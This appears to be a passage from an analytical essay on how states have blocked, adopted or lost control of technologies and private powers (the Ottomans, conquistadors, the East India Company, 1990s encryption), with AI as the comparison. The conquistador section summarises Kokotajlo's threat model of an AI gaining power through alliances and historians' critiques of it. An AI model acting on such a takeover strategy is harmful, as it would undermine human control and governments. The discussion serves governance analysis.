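| Decision | Chance that citizens overthrow him | Chance that a foreign power could conquer him | Chance that he keeps power |
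|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | 30% | 12% | 62% |
| Refuses | 20% | 20% | 64% |

The ruler is slightly more likely to lose power if he adopts the technology, and he adopts it only because power over a richer country is worth more. Russia's and Japan's rulers faced this dilemma, since they risked overthrow from within if they permitted the technology and defeat from outside if they blocked it.

Some rulers will still choose to block. In the example, they do so when $\mu$ is between 0.26 and 0.33, compared with 0.17 to 0.41 without the foreign threat. China's Qing dynasty, which fell in 1911, may have been in this position. It promoted some modern enterprises after its defeats by European powers, but prohibited foreigners from building railways or opening mines and confined their businesses to certain ports.

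The dilemma also shows that selection can push in opposite directions at once. Competition between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies, but competition for power inside a state can favour a ruler who keeps them out. People now use the first point to argue against slowing AI development while China competes. Russia's rulers felt the external danger first, since the war took three years and the revolution came half a century later. A ruler who thinks mainly about the next few years may therefore permit a technology that later brings down his successors.

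### Cardwell's law

Rulers can block a technology for a long time if no foreign power is close enough to punish them for it. The Tokugawa government suppressed firearms, which Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, cites as a successful attempt to keep a monopoly on violence. Japan went without an arms race for about two centuries and then faced modern warships.

The British historian Donald Cardwell, whom Econlib quotes, observed that nations stay highly inventive only for historically brief periods. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. In Reason's *Creative Forces* (1993), he attributes it to people who prospered from existing technology and use the influence they gained to fight its replacements through laws, professional rules and sometimes violence. Seventeenth-century Holland and early nineteenth-century Britain led the world in technology and later fell behind.

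In printing, innovators became opponents of innovation. Scribes' guilds in Europe fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost. The printers then formed their own guilds. As late as 1772, the master printers of Basel took legal steps to prevent Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

Mokyr puts more weight than Acemoglu and Robinson do on resistance from people with an economic stake in old methods. Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group powerful enough to block a technology could instead allow it and use that power to take a share of the gains, so the group should resist only if it also expects to lose its power. Mokyr replies, in effect, that losers are rarely compensated in this way because it is hard to identify them and measure their losses. Economic losses and fear of losing power probably both led to resistance. Threatened craftsmen would have had reason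 to resist machines under any ruler, but Francis I refused a railway even though he had no craft to protect.

In simulations by Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, a country on its own eventually stagnates under fairly general assumptions. Opponents of innovation only have to win completely once, because after that no new technology can get started. If they had a 10% chance of doing so in each generation, a country would have only a 12% chance of still being open to innovation after 20 generations. But when several economies compete, the group can keep innovating even if each member would have stagnated alone. Another country takes the lead, inventors move to places that welcome them, and governments that fall behind face pressure to catch up. Mokyr warns that a world government would remove this pressure, since no rival could take over when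 it turned against new ideas.

Rivalry between rulers makes it hard for any one of them to keep a useful technology out for good, but it is not enough to produce innovation. An essay on VoxEU acknowledges the objection that other regions, including the Indian subcontinent, were also politically fragmented.

Countries that were best at adopting new methods in one century often resisted them in another. This pattern, known as Cardwell's law, is a further reason to doubt that states keep their ability to handle new technologies. Losing technological leadership also rarely destroys a state. The Netherlands and Britain both lost it and are still independent, so selection has not removed countries that became less open to innovation.

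### Guns and printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman sultans were quick to adopt firearms but very slow to adopt the printing press. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades their standing infantry, the janissaries, had begun to use them. By the mid-fifteenth century the Ottomans had more firepower than their European and Asian opponents. The first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic script, published its first book in 1729, almost three centuries after printing with movable type began in Europe.

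*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that Ottoman sultans judged guns and the printing press by their effect on tax revenue. A ruler's revenue depends on how much his people produce and on the share he can collect, and he can collect more if they consider him legitimate or fear him. Guns helped the sultans conquer land and made soldiers better at enforcing taxes. Printing would have increased output too, but it threatened the religious scholars, who controlled religious teaching and told people that the sultan had a right to rule.

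Their model lets a ruler permit some uses of a technology and forbid others. If $\theta$ measures how fully people may use it, starting at 1 for no use, his revenue is proportional to

$$\theta e^{k\theta},$$

where $k$ is negative if the technology damages his legitimacy. Suppose that $k=-0.5$ and that unrestricted use corresponds to $\theta=3$. His revenue is 0.61 under a complete ban, 0.74 if he allows use up to $\theta=2$ and 0.67 if he allows everything, so he does best by regulating the technology. If $k$ were below $-1$, he would ban it completely.

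The sultans treated printers differently according to script. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, neither of which threatened the Muslim scholars. Coşgel and colleagues argue that in Western Europe the Church had lost much of its importance as a source of royal legitimacy by 1450, so kings had less reason to protect it from printing. A printer unwelcome in one European state could also move to another.

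Many historians write that Bayezid II banned printing in Ottoman Turkish in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Nobody has produced either edict. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge this but still infer that some severe restriction existed, because the decree permitting the press in the 1720s reads as though it were lifting one. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottoman writers and modern historians later adopted. According to *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), the historian John-Paul Ghobrial suggests that the restriction applied only to non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims.

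The religious scholars' opposition to printing is also in doubt. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that they helped run the Ottoman presses from the beginning. The empire's chief religious authority issued a ruling that allowed printing and appointed three judges to check the books for errors. Senior judges revived the press after its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, died. But the ruling excluded books on Islamic law, theology and scripture, the subjects on which the scholars' authority rested, which fits Coşgel and colleagues' argument quite well.

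Weak demand may explain much of the delay in printing. Perhaps 2% or 3% of the Ottoman population could read even around 1800, and the approved press and its successors published only 33 books in the eighteenth century. Since so few books appeared after the government gave permission, a ban can't have been the only obstacle. The contrast between guns and printing is real, but it is not clear evidence that a ruler blocked a technology to protect himself.

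A better documented case from the same empire involves the janissaries, the troops who had benefited from the earlier technology. Sultan Selim III tried to modernise the army and the tax system in the 1790s, partly because he feared Russia. The janissaries saw his reforms as a threat to their position. In 1807 they joined other established groups to depose him, and the chief religious authority issued a ruling that made the deposition lawful. A later sultan, Mahmud II, restarted the reforms in 1826, after further military defeats, and could carry them through only because he had broken the janissaries' power.

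## Conquistadors and the East India Company

The janissaries who deposed Selim III belonged to the state they turned against, but outsiders have also taken over states, sometimes as private ventures with their own money and soldiers. Expeditions that began with a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century, and the East India Company, a London trading company, became the ruler of Bengal in the eighteenth. These are the strongest precedents for the idea that a company with better technology could overpower a government. But the Spanish Crown and the British Parliament later took control of the conquerors.

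### How small forces took large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) uses three commanders who started with very little to answer a doubt about whether an AI could seize power. Doubters often point out that an AI would start in one laboratory with few resources, and conclude that it would need godlike technology to outmatch everyone else.

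| Commander | Own troops | Allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, from 80,000 to 300,000 defenders |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some Inca generals and their followers | Captured the emperor and ruled through puppets |
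| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Local forces in many battles | Seized strategic ports |

The conquistadors' equipment was only moderately better than their opponents'. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left. He attributes the rest of the Europeans' advantage to strategy and diplomacy, which they had practised. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa. The Aztec and Inca emperors had never dealt with such visitors, and both let the Spaniards come close enough to take them hostage.

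In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a commander never has to defeat everyone at once. An army of 500 soldiers needs fewer than eight doublings to reach 100,000.

The usual objection is that disease explains the conquests. Smallpox swept through Mexico between Cortés's flight from Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 and his final assault in May 1521, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during a plague and a civil war. When critics raised this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three histories. He argued that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds even if disease had cost an empire 90% of its strength.

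Critics replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it nearly all its ability to fight. This had not happened in Mexico by 1521. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and the Aztecs still fielded at least 80,000 warriors. The objection is stronger for Peru, where the civil war had also left some Inca generals willing to side with the Spanish.

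Historians also dispute the premise that a small Spanish force won these wars by itself. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books and finds that the historians who wrote them now ask why so many different people joined the fighting, rather than how a handful of Spaniards beat huge empires. Stefan Rinke describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, which the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined for their own political aims. Matthew Restall now considers even the phrase "native allies" misleading, because local leaders often started the alliances. George Lovell and his co-authors call the conquest of Guatemala at least as much an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one.

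This supports Kokotajlo's claim that alliances decided the outcome, but it suggests Spanish cunning mattered less. The allies supplied about 99% of the soldiers at Tenochtitlan and had good reasons to fight without being tricked. Spanish control also took much longer to establish than the famous battles suggest. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the conquerors at first left many local rulers and tribute systems in place. In Guatemala their former Kaqchikel allies rebelled twice, and Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

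An account based on the allies' aims also has to explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling the Tlaxcalans, breaking the treaties they had signed. Kokotajlo suspects that the Spaniards, despite their feuds, were united in the ways that mattered. Ships are another likely reason, since Spain could keep sending people and weapons to Mexico, while no Mexican ruler could threaten Spain.

Sea power explains even more of what Afonso did. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. They deferred to the great Asian empires on land and controlled Asian waters largely by default, because those empires cared little about war and trade at sea. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that the expeditions overseas lacked the changes that had transformed warfare inside Europe. Afonso took ports but did not conquer the empires behind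 them. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Red Sea trade route stayed open.

Kokotajlo counts all three campaigns as "non-state entities conquering states", but Afonso served the king of Portugal. In *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, Phillips and Sharman (2020) treat Portuguese Asia as a state enterprise and contrast it with the Spanish conquests, which private adventurers armed and financed.

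The choice of cases also favours success. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Dyck's review covers two better-documented failures. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, lost much of his expedition in the snow of the Andes in 1534 and 1535, and found that another Spaniard had reached Quito first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but lost it in 1556. A small private force could evidently win an empire, but the odds were much worse than the three famous cases imply.

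### From trader to ruler of Bengal

Spain licensed its adventurers one expedition at a time. England and the Netherlands created more durable organisations, which the historian Philip Stern calls company-states. Shareholders owned them and expected a profit, but their charters also let them wage war, make treaties, collect taxes and punish criminals outside Europe. In the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company had the most powerful navy between East Africa and the Americas.

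Phillips and Sharman explain why this arrangement often worked better than sending royal officials. A company with its own ships and soldiers did not have to buy protection, and its permanent capital let it survive a failed voyage. It could also give distant employees a stake in its success, for instance by letting them trade on their own account. Portuguese officials, by contrast, served three years in Asia and often spent them diverting the king's revenue to themselves.

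The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the company-state without giving up control, and investors stayed away. French nobles could pay off fines by buying shares in one of these companies, which suggests that few people wanted the shares. A government that hoped to profit from a company-state had to leave it a good deal of independence.

The English East India Company received its charter in 1600. In 1833 the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should rule an empire, although he worked for the Company himself (Stern, 2011). In *The Company-State*, Stern argues that the Company had long been a kind of government, collecting taxes, making war and founding colonies well before it conquered Bengal.

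The East India Company held little Indian territory in 1700. The Mughal emperor ruled more than 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry, so the Company won its privileges by negotiation. The emperors then lost control of the provinces, and governors such as the nawab of Bengal began to rule independently. When war between Britain and France spread to India in the 1740s, the Company recruited many more sepoys, Indian soldiers whom it trained in European tactics.

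In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with the help of a Royal Navy squadron and then plotted with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, to overthrow Siraj. At Plassey in June 1757 Clive had 1,100 Europeans and 2,100 sepoys against 68,000 men, according to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare. Clive won, but Mir Jafar had kept a large part of the nawab's army out of the battle. Mir Jafar became nawab, and the Company gained about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000.

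The Company took over the revenue of Mir Jafar and his successor by exploiting their need for its troops. Weapons and Warfare's *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760* describes how Company officials persuaded Mir Jafar to retire in 1760 in favour of his son-in-law, Mir Kasim. The new nawab assigned the Company the revenues of more districts in return for soldiers. When he challenged its exemption from inland tolls in 1763, it sent the soldiers to arrest him. The arrest failed, but he lost the war that followed and was removed by an army he had paid for, as the Estates of Brandenburg had been a century earlier.

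Mir Kasim found allies, including the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. In 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated their army of nearly 40,000 at Buxar, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The following year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* treats this grant as the turning point, because the revenue paid for an army that could conquer more territory, which yielded more revenue.

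In 1778 the Company and the Crown together had about 70,000 Indian and 11,000 European soldiers in India. By 1805 the Company alone had more than 150,000 troops, a standing army larger than the regular British Army. The National Army Museum gives a figure of 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

Bengal's government kept its formal offices long after it had lost its power. The nawab retained his title, and the Company still called itself a loyal vassal of the emperor.

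### How the Spanish Crown recovered Peru

Cortés had sailed to Mexico illegally. A Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. He still asked the king, Charles V, to approve what he had done. Charles made him governor of the conquered territory in 1522 and later put others in charge.

Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo openly rebelled. In 1542 Charles issued the New Laws, which restricted the *encomiendas*, grants of Indigenous tribute and labour that had made the conquerors rich. The first viceroy of Peru, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 to enforce them. *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru* recounts that he spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never fought, because his own side betrayed him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped, raised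 another force and died after losing the battle of Iñaquito in January 1546. The rebels now held western South America from Panama to Chile.

Charles considered sending an army but could not have supplied it over such a distance, according to the biographical article *Pedro de la Gasca*. Instead he sent Gasca, a cleric, with full powers to negotiate. By then the Crown had withdrawn the law that the holders of encomiendas hated most, which would have stopped them from passing their grants to their heirs. Gasca offered pardons, and Gonzalo's commanders at Panama handed over the city and the fleet. One of Gonzalo's captains had urged him to make himself king, but Gonzalo hesitated. In April 1548 most of his army deserted him on a battlefield near Cuzco, and Gasca had him executed.

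*El perdón real de Carlos V* credits the royal pardon with reconciling the settlers to the Crown. Escudero (2020), in *El ocaso de los conquistadores*, emphasises that a stagnant economy and the cost of the war had eroded Gonzalo's authority. The two explanations are compatible, because the rebels were fighting to keep their property, and a pardon with a valid royal title protected it better than a leader whose war was making them poorer. The Crown had no army in Peru when Gasca arrived, but it could offer settlers a valid title to their property, which Gonzalo could not.

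### How Parliament absorbed the Company

The British government had an easier task than Charles V, because the East India Company's directors, shareholders and bankers lived in London. The Company also needed its charter to exist, and Parliament could charter a rival. It did so in 1698 in return for a loan of £2 million to the state, and the old company had to merge with the new one to survive.

Ministers at first preferred to share the profits of Bengal. From 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and customs duties on its imports at one time supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. Then famine in Bengal, military spending and overgenerous dividends left it unable to pay its debts. In 1772 it asked the government for help, and Parliament attached conditions. Over the next 86 years it took away the Company's powers a few at a time:

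| Act | The Company's situation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Close to bankruptcy; received a loan of £1.4 million | Parliament named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and the directors had to show ministers their correspondence |
| 1784 | Short of money again after more wars | A government Board of Control gained authority over civil, military and revenue policy |
| 1813 | Needed its charter renewed | Other British merchants could trade with India; the Company kept its monopoly on tea and trade with China |
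| 1833 | Needed its charter renewed | The Company stopped trading and governed India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Had lost control of much of its own army | The Crown took over its territory, government and troops |

Money and the charter gave Parliament its best opportunities to control the Company, but the Company depended on Britain in other ways. It needed the Royal Navy against France, and it borrowed Crown regiments in emergencies. Its claim to govern depended both on conquest and on British courts and foreign governments accepting its acts as lawful.

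The East India Company's officers mostly hoped to make a fortune and retire to Britain, where Parliament could investigate them and courts could seize their property. Clive had to defend his fortune before the House of Commons in 1773, and Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, faced an impeachment trial from 1788 to 1795. Both escaped punishment, so the threat was weaker than it looked, but they still had to take it seriously.

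These ties help explain why the Company's army never threatened Britain, even though it was larger than Britain's own. Most of its soldiers were Indians with no reason to fight in Britain, and the British navy controlled the sea route. In 1809 more than 90% of the European officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied, but they were trying to overthrow the local governor, and they failed.

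The Company fought back in Parliament, where some of its directors and former employees had seats. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed a bill to transfer its government and its appointments to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, and George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government. An act passed the next year left the Company in charge of most appointments, which were a valuable source of favours.

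The Company's officers became a lobby of their own. Henry Dundas, the minister who dominated the Board of Control, saw no good reason to defend India with "any other troops than those employed" elsewhere in the empire (quoted in Ingram, 1973, *The role of the Indian Army*), but the Company kept a separate officer corps until 1858. Its shareholders also did well when they lost their business, because the act of 1833 guaranteed them an annual dividend of 10.5%, paid from Indian taxes.

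The Company's influence in Britain won it decades of delay and generous compensation, but each of the five acts left it with less power than before. From India, its hold on the British state could look stronger. The historian David Armitage (TLS, 2021) cites Ghulam Husain Khan, a minor Mughal aristocrat who had worked for the Company and wrote a history of his times in the 1780s. Khan believed that the Company had the English king in its power and dominated Parliament. The later acts suggest that its influence was weaker than he believed.

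Phillips and Sharman attribute much of the decline to the cost of ruling. Armies and administrators came to cost more than trade and conquest brought in, just as European states were becoming able to govern distant territory themselves. The rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's sepoys, ended its rule.

The other leading company-states also lost their powers to states. The Dutch West India Company closed in 1792 and the Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800, and the Dutch state took over their territories. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its right to govern in 1870 in return for payment and survived as an ordinary business. None of the four displaced the government that had chartered it. But they all came from just two countries, so they are far from independent tests.

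### Foreign governments and the government at home

The East India Company displaced the government of Bengal while remaining subject to Parliament. The nawab had no hold over the Company except force, and he had come to depend on its soldiers. Parliament could cancel the Company's charter, refuse it a loan in London or put Clive on trial, and it did not need the Company's soldiers to stay in power. The size of the Company's army can't explain why it displaced one government and not the other, since that army eventually outnumbered Britain's.

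Private ventures have therefore displaced foreign governments much more successfully than their own. An AI company's home government has much the same control over it as Parliament had over the East India Company. A foreign government that ran its offices on the AI company's models would have much less control, and would be closer to the nawab's position.

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes early versions of this dependence. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. In 2022 Elon Musk cut off the Ukrainian military's access to his Starlink satellites during its war with Russia, without having to persuade any Ukrainian official. One contributor, Alina Utrata, argues that such control over computer systems distinguishes technology companies from the old company-states. Two others, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, stress that the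 US government often enlists these companies in its rivalry with China. A foreign government might then face the company and its home state together, as the nawab faced Clive and the Royal Navy.

Utrata also gives an example from the United States. In 2025 Musk led a new government department whose staff gained access to the Treasury's payment systems and locked officials at other agencies out of their computers. The East India Company attempted nothing so close to the centre of its own country's government. But the president had brought Musk in, and Musk's time in government was brief.

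The comparison with Parliament is weakest on where a company can use its power. The East India Company could bring money and influence back to Britain, but not, realistically, 150,000 sepoys. An AI company's models can work in its home country as easily as abroad. If the home government came to rely on them for its police, army and tax collection, it would begin to resemble the nawab's government, even though it still had the formal power to revoke the company's licence.

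When the home states took over from the conquerors, they also did not restore the governments that the conquerors had displaced. Gasca recovered Peru for Charles V, and the act of 1858 gave India to the British Crown, which ruled it for another 89 years.

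## Encryption in the 1990s and AI in many hands

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 2000 it had largely given up. No government can control a mathematical method that thousands of people know in the way Parliament could control the East India Company, by summoning its directors or cancelling its charter. Similarly, some people who expect AI to weaken governments worry less about one dominant company than about so many people having powerful tools that no agency can keep up.

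### How the US government tried to control encryption

For most of the twentieth century, armies and intelligence agencies were almost the only users of good encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that gives each person two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people use this method for ordinary email.

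The FBI feared that encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for crime. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, quotes a classified FBI report from 1992 that proposed prohibiting any encryption the police could not read in real time. No law then restricted encryption inside the United States, but export law treated it as a munition, and regulators usually refused export licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. The times below are for a computer that tests a billion keys a second.

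| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | US export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | The usual limit until 1996 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | Open from 1996 to companies that promised to develop a way to recover keys, and from 1998 without that promise |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years | Mostly free from 2000 |

The export limit also weakened encryption at home, because many companies could not afford to make two versions and sold Americans the weak one. The rule was also awkward to apply to knowledge. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the State Department let an engineer export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

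In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephones. The chip used a strong encryption method chosen by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's key, and would release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy enough devices to make it the standard. The FBI believed the chip would have to be compulsory, according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, which draws on documents the privacy group obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

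Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the part that gave police access. The government then offered software companies looser export limits if they set up key escrow themselves, but this also failed. In September 1999 the White House announced the end of nearly all export controls on retail encryption products, and the new rules came out in January 2000.

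### Why the government gave way

Kehl and colleagues, whose organisation favours strong encryption, credit a broad coalition of companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups. Jarvis and Martin tried to separate the causes by interviewing 11 participants, including the NSA's former chief lawyer and a co-chair of the White House's committee on encryption. Most interviewees thought the main cause was technology companies' fear of losing foreign sales.

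The other explanations for the policy's collapse fitted less well. PGP was too hard for most people to use. Blaze published his discovery in 1994, but the government pursued key escrow until 1997. Judges disagreed about whether the export rules violated free speech, and the committee's co-chair recalled that the committee never treated those cases as important in its policy papers. One interviewee, a former NSA technical director, disagreed and gave most of the credit to court rulings and public anger about privacy. The interviews can't settle the matter, because the interviewees had reputations to protect and were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier. But the timing supports the majority view, because the policy collapsed soon after the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow in 1997.

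The companies' case was persuasive because the US government did not control a chokepoint in the supply of encryption. By 1999 more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products, and these were about as good as American ones. Foreign criminals could therefore buy strong encryption even if Washington restricted exports, and American companies would lose the sales. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former lawyer, thought that nobody had examined the claim about sales very closely, but added that nobody relied on the NSA for market studies.

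The government lost on one policy, but ministers and officials kept their posts, and the companies had no wish to take over their work. In the end, the government wanted the economic growth those companies were producing more than it wanted easier wiretaps.

### How surveillance adapted

The government had already begun to protect its access in other ways. A 1994 law required telephone companies to keep their new digital networks open to wiretaps, but did not require them to decrypt what their customers had encrypted.

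From 2000 the NSA secretly spent billions of dollars to get around encryption, according to the Benton Institute's *NSA Foils Much Internet Encryption*. Its methods included supercomputers, court orders and private persuasion, according to *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues), which draws on documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013) describes one programme that cost $250 million a year and worked with technology companies to put weaknesses into their products.

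The NSA could often get people's data without breaking encryption. The internet had spread encryption widely, but it had also led people to move their email, photographs and files onto the servers of a few large companies, which could usually read them. This gave the government a new chokepoint. PRISM, a programme that began in 2007, collected such data and contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Google and Apple denied taking part.

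Snowden's leak made some of this harder. Apple and Google began to encrypt phones by default, and in 2016 Apple fought the FBI in court over a terrorist's locked iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after reportedly finding a third party who could break in. The US government never gained the guaranteed access it had wanted in 1993, but it still reads a great deal. For the selection argument, this is a good example of a state adapting after failing to block a technology. The public had less say over the result, because Congress and the press had debated key escrow openly but knew little about the methods that replaced it.

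### Why atomic energy was different

The US government had much more success controlling atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954, and then only with a licence, and did not let them own the fuel until 1964.

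Secrecy was the weakest part of this monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, with help from spies. But a private group that learned the same secrets would still have needed kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make these are large, expensive and hard to hide. Encryption had no similar physical barrier, since anyone with an ordinary computer could use it.

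The government also started from a stronger position in 1946 than it did with encryption, when it faced an industry that already had customers. The government had built the plants itself during the war, so it did not have to take them from anyone, and no established industry was lobbying to sell reactors abroad.

### Hammond's case that AI will overload governments

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to spread widely, as printing did. In *AI and Leviathan* he compares it to cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. Society could abandon its ideas about privacy, rebuild its homes with thicker walls or create an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. Voluntary restraint would fail, because each person gains from having the glasses whatever others do.

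Hammond draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain which jobs governments do. Coase argued that companies employ people, rather than hiring a contractor for each task, when finding, bargaining with and monitoring contractors would cost too much. Hammond argues that governments similarly do some jobs because private agreements would be too expensive to arrange.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage a year to each of 10,000 households, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. The filter would prevent $300,000 of damage, so everyone could gain from a deal. But if bargaining costs $40 per household, the deal costs $400,000 to arrange and nobody makes it. A regulator that can order the filter at a cost of $50,000 is then worth having. If AI agents can bargain for $1 per household, the private deal costs $10,000 to arrange, which is less than the cost of the regulator.

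Cheaper monitoring can also enlarge a government. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century partly because railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials. But he expects AI to favour private organisations, because they adopt it faster than governments do and constitutional rights restrict them less. If AI could detect lies from a person's face, a defendant in a US court could still refuse the test, but an employer could secretly record an interview and run the test anyway.

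Hammond then describes what might happen if the US government changed little. Between 2032 and 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, and more disputes go to private arbitrators that use AI judges. AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that the tax agency audits far fewer of them. Consumers come to trust private platforms' safety ratings more than government inspectors. Later in the 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own drones and camera networks. After 2040, many cities become company towns that sell security along with housing.

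The overload depends on how quickly each side adopts AI. An agency that receives 10,000 filings and can examine 1,000 covers 10% of them. If AI lets the public submit five times as many filings but only doubles the number the agency can examine, coverage falls to 4%. If the agency's output grows by the same factor as the filings, coverage stays at 10%, however capable the AI is.

The selection argument, that surviving states are good at adapting, therefore conflicts with Hammond's main assumption. Hammond thinks competition disciplines governments, but more weakly than it disciplines companies. The rarity of conquest since 1945 supports him on that point.

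Hammond's argument is less convincing about security. Private guards with good cameras may replace police in dealing with burglars, but they can't stop an army. He says he gave up anarchism when he realised that a patchwork of small self-governing communities would be open to conquest and would merge back into states. In his scenario for the 2040s, strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours. States survive in this scenario, though some governments, including that of the US, lose much of their power.

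### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) also considers the opposite danger. It uses the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who modelled why rulers blocked railways. A free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a public strong enough to restrain it. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", and one that grows too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan".

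The corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can help either of them. Factories, for example, brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress.

AI could strengthen the state by letting it see and punish far more. Police rarely stop drivers who roll slowly through an empty junction. But when Tesla's self-driving software did the same, US regulators could see it in every car at once, and Tesla recalled the software in 2022. AI could also replace many of the officials who make decisions, leaving control with a few people at the top.

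However, AI could help people hide money in structures too complicated for investigators to follow, and billions of AI agents could produce more activity than any agency could inspect. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping human officials in charge of automated decisions and using privacy technology that can confirm one fact about a person without revealing the rest of their data.

A theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute, and this one gives little guidance on which is more likely in a particular country. Both can also happen together. After the 1990s the US government could no longer keep strong encryption from the public, yet it watched more of what people did online. Similarly, a future government could know a lot about its citizens but have little control over the companies that supply its AI.

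### Which parts of AI a government can control

AI has some parts that resemble uranium and others that resemble encryption.

| Part of AI | Who can obtain it | What a government can control |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Customers of a few manufacturers | Production, sales and exports |
| Large data centres | Organisations with a great deal of money and electricity | Sites, power supplies and the buildings |
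| Closed models | Customers of the company that runs them | The company |
| Open-weight models | Anyone who downloads them | Large concentrations of the hardware that runs them, but not the copies |
| Published research | Anyone | Very little |

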